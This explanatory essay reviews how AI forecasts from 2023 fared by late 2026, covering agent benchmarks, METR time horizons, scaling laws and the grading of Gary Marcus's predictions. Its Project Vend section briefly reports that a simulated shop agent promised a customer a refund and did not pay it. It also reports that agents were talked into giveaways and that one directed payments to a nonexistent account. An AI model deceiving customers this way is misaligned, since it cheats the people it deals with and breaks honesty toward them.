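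GAIA's 466 questions have short answers that are easy to check but take several steps to find. LeCun co-wrote the GAIA paper, as did someone who had worked on AutoGPT, one of the systems tested. AutoGPT running GPT-4 answered about 14% of the easiest questions and almost none of the rest. GPT-4 with plugins did better, scoring 15% overall, but people had chosen the plugins for each question, so the score somewhat overstates what it could do on its own. GAIA scores have since become less trustworthy because the answers to 165 questions are public, and an agent that searches the web may come across them.

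SWE-bench uses 2,294 real problems reported in popular Python projects. The AI gets the report and the code, and succeeds if its changes pass the tests written for the real fix. The 2% is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because the models of 2023 had to write the change in one attempt without running anything. In April 2024, researchers at Princeton let GPT-4 search the files and run the code, and it solved 12.5%. SWE-bench also had many unfair problems, such as those with tests that checked for details missing from the report. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the problems and in August 2024 released a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

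Scores on all three benchmarks rose quickly. OpenAI's web agent Operator reached 58% on WebArena in January 2025, and GPT-5.4 solved 67% of a corrected version in March 2026. OpenAI's deep research tool answered 67% of GAIA's public questions in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified in November 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores a few months later because of contamination and remaining faults in the tests.

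Developers now mostly report results on harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The news site LeoDex, in *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index*, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2023, but because the tests are supposed to be harder, the scores if anything understate the progress.

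### How METR measures the length of a task

A percentage on a test gives little idea of how much work an agent can take over. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Ord called much the same quantity a half-life. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

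METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has to estimate the length.

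The AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If k is 1, the chance is 80% for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon and 33% for tasks twice as long.

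The horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when doubling every seven months.

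Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

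In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The latest value is probably best read as "at least 16 hours". METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult.

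The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

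Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years, but not since, was less impressive than it looked.

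A more serious limitation is that METR's main tasks are cleaner than most work, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no need to know a particular company. METR compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### Agents in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks its own researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives the figures for longer tasks.

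The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

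This calculation is rough, especially for the 80% row, which depends on tasks much shorter than those in the table. But it suggests that the tasks agents finish half the time doubled in length about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the tasks they finish reliably hardly got longer. The Rundown AI warns that OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

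The difference between 50% and 80% success rates helps explain a dispute about METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks and 9 minutes for Google's.

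The gap of more than a hundredfold shrinks to roughly sevenfold at 50% success, where the comparison is between at least 16 hours and a little over two. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80% of them. Naam is still right that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can safely work alone for that long in an office.

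Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the software that runs finished models. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", but still valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

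Epoch AI set a higher standard by testing models on its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. None of the six models tested in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues consider these tasks closer to real work than most benchmarks because the models have to gather context and use tools.

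This is consistent with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI's researchers mostly delegate tasks they think an agent might manage, whereas Epoch tested tasks its staff have to do anyway. A report that earns two-thirds of the marks can also save an employee some time without being good enough to publish.

Results on freelance work are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, agents do projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. Another test uses office projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and files to read. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles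 with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 had the best score but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

The doubts of 2023 were therefore partly right. The low scores accurately described that year's agents, but anyone who took them to mean that LLM agents would keep failing at looking things up, using websites and fixing bugs was proved wrong within about two years. A more careful sceptic could have said that passing such tests wouldn't make an agent a dependable employee, and so far that has been true.

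### Letting an AI run a shop

In spring 2025, as Suleyman's two years were running out, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. When staff asked for tungsten cubes, it bought them and sold them at a loss. Staff also talked it into discounts, and it told some customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

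Newer models did better in a second phase but were still easy to exploit. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar vending machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters persuaded the agent to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5. The agent ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Agents have been much more successful in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. This sixteenfold return was well above the tenfold Suleyman asked for, but the suppliers and customers were simulated and the sums were tiny. The agent also kept some money by promising a customer a refund and not paying it.

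There is no public record of an AI passing the $1 million test. The two-year version of Suleyman's prediction has *failed*, and the five-year versions are *not yet due*. In September 2023, he also forecast that within five years everyone would have a personal AI assistant that knows them and their history, as reported in Tech Newsday's *DeepMind's co-founder predicts AI assistants for everyone within 5 years* (2023). That forecast is also *not yet due*.

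The test is probably too hard to be a good measure of agents' usefulness, since very few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million of profit in a few months. A single success wouldn't prove much either. If 100 people each tried it with an agent that had a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success. A fairer version would give many agents the same sum, count every result, including losses, and compare the results with those of people who started with the same amount.

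## Would bigger models stop getting better?

In September 2023, three months after proposing his $1 million test, Suleyman predicted that AI companies would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. Other well-known people thought making LLMs larger had nearly stopped improving them. No company has announced a model anywhere near as large as Suleyman predicted, but AI still improved greatly because developers found ways to get much more out of the computation they had.

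### Plateaus and a thousandfold increase

In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that this was "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" (quoted in Fortune by Meyer, 2023). According to The Decoder, he compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster chip clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Hardly anyone now cares about a phone's clock speed, but phones are far more powerful than those old computers. He expected LLMs to keep improving "in other ways". Meyer took him to be making a broader claim, that ever-bigger LLMs were not the future.

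Bill Gates was more pessimistic that October. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* reports that he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He called the earlier jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 "incredible". He admitted that he could be wrong, and that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, expected GPT-5 to be significantly better. He also thought AI would become much cheaper and more reliable within two to five years. Some headlines were less careful, such as *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI's GPT-5 won't be much better* (Das, 2023).

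Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, said that "everybody I think pretty much agrees" that the LLMs of the time "aren't going to make it", meaning that they would not lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2023). He complained that they were getting slower and more expensive, and that they failed at problems that require trying something and backtracking, unless their training data included something similar.

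Another worry was that developers would run out of text to train on. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch compared the growth of training datasets with the world's supply of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers. They forecast that developers would probably exhaust that supply before 2026.

Suleyman made his forecast in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023) quotes him as saying that models would be 1,000 times larger "than they currently are". He added that his company, Inflection, would train a model 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

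That December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out both sides in *Will scaling work?*, written as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. He guessed there was a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do most mental work) by 2040. He put the chance that the sceptic was right and LLMs were a dead end at 30%.

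### A scaling law in numbers

The curve OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's final error was a scaling law, a formula that relates the error to the size of the training run. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to measure this error, using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 1.39 if it is 25%. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity.

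The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The 1.69 is a floor, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. Other researchers later got somewhat different constants from the same data, but the curve has the same shape.

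| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 |

In the table, the first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next lowers it by only 0.06. People who believed in scaling laws therefore already expected diminishing returns, at least as measured by loss. Each hundredfold increase also needs ten times as much text, which is why people worried about data.

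### Why the loss doesn't predict skills

Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is very hard. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

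One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on finding the key step of an argument. If a model's probability for the right token rises from 1% to 90% in those cases, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is far too little to notice on a chart.

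Another reason is that errors accumulate over many steps, as in LeCun's formula. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task 0.5% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99% raises that to 61%. Someone who tested only the whole task as the model improved would see almost no successes for a long time, and then a sudden jump.

Neither skeptics nor believers could tell from a model's loss alone what it would be able to do. Even if Gates had known GPT-5's loss to three decimal places, he might still not have known whether people would find it much better than GPT-4. Patel's believer argued that a trend that had lasted through eight orders of magnitude of computation would probably last through eight more. But even if the loss had kept falling as predicted, he couldn't have worked out from it when an AI could write a good scientific paper.

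Patel's sceptic extended what he called "handwavy" scaling curves and estimated that building an AI that could reliably write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations, about a billion times more than the largest models of 2023 had used. By late 2026, AI systems were producing important new mathematics with far less computation than that.

### One thousand times what?

Suleyman made his forecast relative to the models of the time. He said "than they currently are", and in the next sentence he compared Inflection's plans with "the current frontier models". In September 2023 the frontier was GPT-4. OpenAI never published how much computation GPT-4 used, but estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Patel's essay implies a similar figure, since he put the largest models at about 10²⁶ and wrote that Google's Gemini Ultra used almost five times as much as GPT-4.

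Suleyman probably meant computation when he said "larger", because he had just called on Google DeepMind to declare how much computation it was using to train Gemini. He could also have meant the number of parameters, but a model with a thousand times more parameters would still need at least a thousand times more computation to train, unless it trained on less text or used only some of its parameters at a time.

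His forecast therefore amounts to

1,000 × 2 × 10²⁵ = 2 × 10²⁸ operations

by September 2026. Anthropic's figures are the best evidence of what actually happened. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures that December, says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used much less. So they used at most five times as much as GPT-4, and Suleyman's figure is at least 200 times too high for them. Anthropic hadn't planned it that way. In early 2025, according to a note quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be "much bigger".

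Other companies have trained larger models. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times as many as GPT-4, but only one-fortieth of Suleyman's figure. Most developers publish nothing about the size of their training runs, so outsiders cannot rule out a larger one. But 2 × 10²⁸ operations would take a million chips nearly eight months, if each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A company probably could not have done this by September 2026 without anyone finding out.

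The promise about Inflection was even less realistic, because the company didn't have enough chips to keep it. A model 100 times larger than GPT-4 would have needed 2 × 10²⁷ operations to train. Inflection had 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At a realistic rate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would have taken about seven years. Training a single model on all of them for the full 18 months would have produced one about 20 times larger than GPT-4. Suleyman left Inflection for Microsoft in March 2024, a year before the deadline.

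Both of Suleyman's forecasts about size have *failed*. The models of 2026 may be as good as a GPT-4 made with 1,000 times more computation would have been, since algorithms have improved a lot, but that is a different claim. His forecasts were a developer's promises with dates attached, and they show that inside knowledge doesn't help much if the speaker hasn't done the arithmetic.

### Better models with the same loss

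If the leading models didn't grow a thousandfold, their improvement must have come mostly from something other than size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and in 2020 co-wrote the first famous paper on scaling laws for LLMs.

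The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. Both sets of figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest to a fair test of whether a bigger model would help, because it was larger than OpenAI's earlier models and wasn't a reasoning model. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, so more pretraining did help. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, and o3 gained 22. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Similarly, three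 versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025 had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Some of this improvement came from computation at answering time, since o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4o isn't. It is difficult to say how much. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and the intermediate text all arrived within a few months of each other. The three also depend on each other, because a model has to learn to use a long answer well.

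Reinforcement learning also needs a good pretrained model to start from. As Patel's believer explained in 2023, training can reward a model for a correct proof only if the model sometimes produces one. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is 0.02%, so there is almost never anything to reward. The believer expected success rates to climb from 1% to 10% to 90%, which describes fairly well how developers later trained reasoning models.

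The sceptic answered that nobody had demonstrated a way to increase a model's underlying abilities with reinforcement learning. That was reasonable in December 2023, but it became much less convincing nine months later with the release of o1-preview. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, dates the start of a new era to that release.

### More from the same computation

Better algorithms and better data also let developers reach the same performance with less computation. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also thinks that a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any single training run. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, because it wants American laws to apply to smaller training runs than they do now. But a company trying to impress investors would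 be more likely to exaggerate its computation than to understate it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of data and algorithms. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, slightly less than a doubling each year.

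Patel and Han's largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4, and some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the transformer, which nearly all LLMs use, with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times with 10¹⁷. Patel and Han also warn that filtering the data carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text. So we can probably learn little from their total about frontier models, where the split between data and recipes could be quite different.

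The data shortage that Villalobos and colleagues predicted never visibly slowed developers down. They had estimated the supply of high-quality text at on the order of 10 trillion words. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 trillion words, by September 2024. Developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to use far more of them. They also used synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Patel and Han consider how well synthetic data works a crucial question, but they didn't test it.

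Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024. They dropped the sharp distinction between high-quality text and the rest, and expected developers to use up the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The original date has *failed*, and the revised range is *not yet due*. The trend they extrapolated was real, but they changed what they counted as usable text.

### The end of the pretraining lull

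For a while, pretraining seemed to be stuck. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On this evidence, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* drew a gloomier conclusion from the same history, arguing that AI companies kept making models larger, got less and less for it, and turned to later training that improved performance only on particular kinds of task.

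According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The chart is limited evidence. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer tokens are longer on average and therefore harder to predict, so the chart may understate the improvement in the earlier years if OpenAI didn't correct for this.

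*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It attributes the sudden drop mostly to OpenAI catching up, after two years of failing to scale up its pretraining and saving up research that it then used all at once. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Its models' loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from March 2023 and, if unreleased models count, by 0.025 in the seven months from April 2026. The second rate is about 2.4 times the first, a much milder acceleration than OpenAI's sevenfold one. Something seems to have improved at both companies, but most of OpenAI's acceleration may be specific to OpenAI.

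Whatever the cause, the lull in pretraining was temporary. People who said in 2024 or 2025 that pretraining was finished had extrapolated from a period when the leading company was having trouble with it.

### Diminishing returns and a stall are different things

These arguments, including Gary Marcus's warnings about diminishing returns, often combined the claim that each increase in pretraining would bring a smaller benefit with the claim that AI progress as a whole would therefore slow down or stop. The first claim has *held*, as the scaling law predicts, but the second has *failed*. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Three of the four measures Epoch checked showed acceleration, and the exception was a coding test that gives models just five attempts and no outside tools. In a passage quoted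 on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks, but argued that developers were now also scaling the computation a model uses after training.

Gates's claim of a plateau fit what he could see at the time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and no model since has led for even a third as long. SemiAnalysis thinks GPT-4's lead lasted mainly because OpenAI spent that year making it cheaper and faster rather than smarter. If so, Gates saw the result of one company's priorities and mistook it for a limit of the technology.

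GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, and Gamepressure's *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago* credited Gates with having predicted this. But those users had been using o3 for months, while Gates had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4. METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Gates called incredible. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, five minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It grew about 150-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold in the less than two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is roughly the same pace. GPT-5 was also far better at planning than GPT-4's direct successor. Gates's prediction about GPT-5 has *failed*, although he was close to right about its pretraining. His expectation of cheaper and more reliable AI within two to five years has *held*.

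Altman's remark is *mixed*. He was right that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, and as its head he was well placed to know. But size still mattered. When Anthropic compared four of its late 2026 models, the most capable, Fable 5.2, was also built on the largest pretrained model.

Howard's statement is *mixed* too. The LLMs of December 2023 didn't lead to superintelligence without major changes to their training, and he correctly identified backtracking as the missing piece. In the same talk he speculated about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that might supply it. But he was wrong that pretty much everybody agreed. He named Altman as one of those who did, weeks after Gates had said Altman expected GPT-5 to be significantly better.

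Patel's 70% forecast is *not yet due*, since it runs to 2040. He thought the outcome depended mostly on whether models could learn from their own attempts. They now can, so 70% looks too low. The believer in his essay correctly expected models to learn this way but overestimated how much larger they would get. He talked about making GPT-4 another 10,000 times larger, and some of the best models three years later had used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4.

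## Gary Marcus's predictions and three ways of grading them

Gary Marcus, who began warning in 2022 that the gains from scaling would run out, has probably made more public predictions about AI than any other critic. Marcus, his opponents and two AI systems have graded them. The grades differ mostly because the graders counted different claims and interpreted them differently.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

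On Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus guaranteed in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* that the new model would blow people's minds. He then made "seven dark predictions" about it. He had heard that GPT-4's architecture was much like GPT-3's and expected that, "if so", it would share GPT-3's inability to model how the world works.

| Prediction | Verdict |
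|---|---|
| GPT-4 will make stupid errors that are hard to predict | Held |
| It will solve many old test items, but its reasoning will stay unreliable, especially in long or complex cases | Held |
| Fluent hallucinations will be common and easy to induce | Held |
| Nobody will be able to feed its output reliably into other programs | Mixed |
| By itself, it won't be a general intelligence, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile robot | Held |
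| Getting it to follow human values reliably will remain an unsolved problem | Held |
| Within a decade, the focus will move from scaling LLMs to combining them with other techniques | Not yet due |

This is a good record, but most of the predictions were fairly safe because ChatGPT already had most of these faults, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 warned about invented facts and reasoning errors. The fourth prediction had a mixed result. Developers connected GPT-4 to other programs within weeks, though AutoGPT showed that the results could be very poor. This prediction now looks the least accurate of the list, since every coding agent of 2026 depends on feeding an LLM's output into other programs.

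GPT-4's release didn't change Marcus's mind. He complained that OpenAI had revealed so little about the model that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. He was also more convinced that LeCun was right to call GPT-4 an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI.

In March 2024 he made seven more predictions, this time about the industry. Many companies would have models about as good as GPT-4, with no large advance beyond it. Companies would fight price wars, and hardly any would have a lasting advantage over competitors. Hallucinations would have no robust solution, few businesses would adopt the technology widely, and profits would be modest.

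### His own marks

At the turn of 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus judged all seven of the 2024 predictions "pretty much right on the money". He noted a possible qualification for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He also wrote that his GPT-4 predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, except for the seventh prediction, which was still pending.

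He admitted some misses. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". Misinformation written by AI had spread, but had done less harm than he feared. He gave himself partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment. In December 2022 he had also predicted deaths associated with chatbots, which was much less obvious than his other successful predictions. He counted one such death in 2023 and apparently another in 2024.

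The new predictions came with confidence levels: 17 high, six medium and two low. Including these was an improvement, but some of the high-confidence predictions were very easy, such as that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025. A reader pointed out that even 5% in a single year would be massive. A medium-confidence prediction was that the valuations of major AI companies "could" start to fall that year, but OpenAI's rose to about $500 billion.

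Marcus also reissued his 2022 essay as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, changing little except "GPT-4" to "GPT-5". He revealed this at the end and added that he had been "right on the money" the first time. Most of the predictions do fit GPT-5, which still hallucinates and makes silly mistakes. But GPT-5 was also far better at planning than GPT-4.1. If the same predictions are true of both models, they miss most of what changed between them.

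### What his critics counted

In 2022, Scott Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that larger models would fix the kind of mistakes Marcus collected. Marcus had published lists of things that OpenAI's models got wrong, and later versions quickly got most of them right. Alexander expected the same to happen with the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

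Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander counted how many examples the model got right, whereas Marcus looked at whether it still made the same kinds of mistake.

Alexander also gave a 97% chance that before 2030 a deep-learning language model would be significantly better than those of 2022 "by Gary Marcus' admission", according to *GPT-4*, a wiki page that quotes his blog. The prediction has probably already come true. In May 2026, Marcus (2026) called the coding agent Claude Code the "biggest advance since GPT-4", which implies that GPT-4 was a big advance too.

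In March 2023, Jakub Kraus gave GPT-4 15 problems that Marcus had used to expose GPT-3's failures, and it solved all 15. Retesting only the failures is biased toward showing improvement, though. Suppose a model gets each of 50 questions right 70% of the time. One attempt at each produces about 15 failures, and if the same model tries those 15 again, it will get about ten right without having improved. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-4's result, because such a model would get all 15 right only about once in 200 tries. But the problems had been online for some time, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

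The rerun is also consistent with Marcus's December 2022 prediction that GPT-4 would solve many of the old test items. It counts against his older habit of treating failures on such items as signs that the whole approach was wrong.

Todd (2025), *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, made a more serious complaint. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected that Marcus had drawn conclusions about AI from the mistakes of GPT-4o, the model in the free version of ChatGPT. When Todd put the same questions to o1, it didn't make those mistakes. The criticism was fair, because a test of GPT-4o can't show what the best AI is unable to do. Todd later said he had been unsure the post was a good idea, and he and Marcus reconciled on Twitter.

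One of Todd's readers joked that Marcus would someday complain that AI had solved only five of the six Millennium Prize Problems and needed a new approach for the last one. The joke was a bit unfair, since Marcus later praised the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### 2,218 claims graded by AI

In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt published marcus-claims-dataset on GitHub. His summary, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, describes 2,218 claims from 474 newsletter posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to check the claims because a person spending ten minutes on each would need about 370 hours.

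The process had three stages:

1. *Extraction.* An AI model went through the posts and listed the claims that it considered testable. Each record has the date, the claim, its type (such as descriptive or causal), its target, and a deadline if there is one.
2. *Grading.* Claude gave each claim a status, such as "supported", according to its own judgment of the evidence on 2 March 2026. ChatGPT worked separately on 164 broader themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies.
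3. *Reconciliation.* Goldblatt compared the two sets of results. They agreed on the clearest groups, such as claims about security vulnerabilities and about an AI bubble, and disagreed on some borderline cases.

Goldblatt explained much of this in a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage. He said the figures in his essay came from Claude's grades and that he used ChatGPT's as a cautious cross-check. The reconciliation therefore gives some reason to trust the broad pattern, but it doesn't correct the individual grades.

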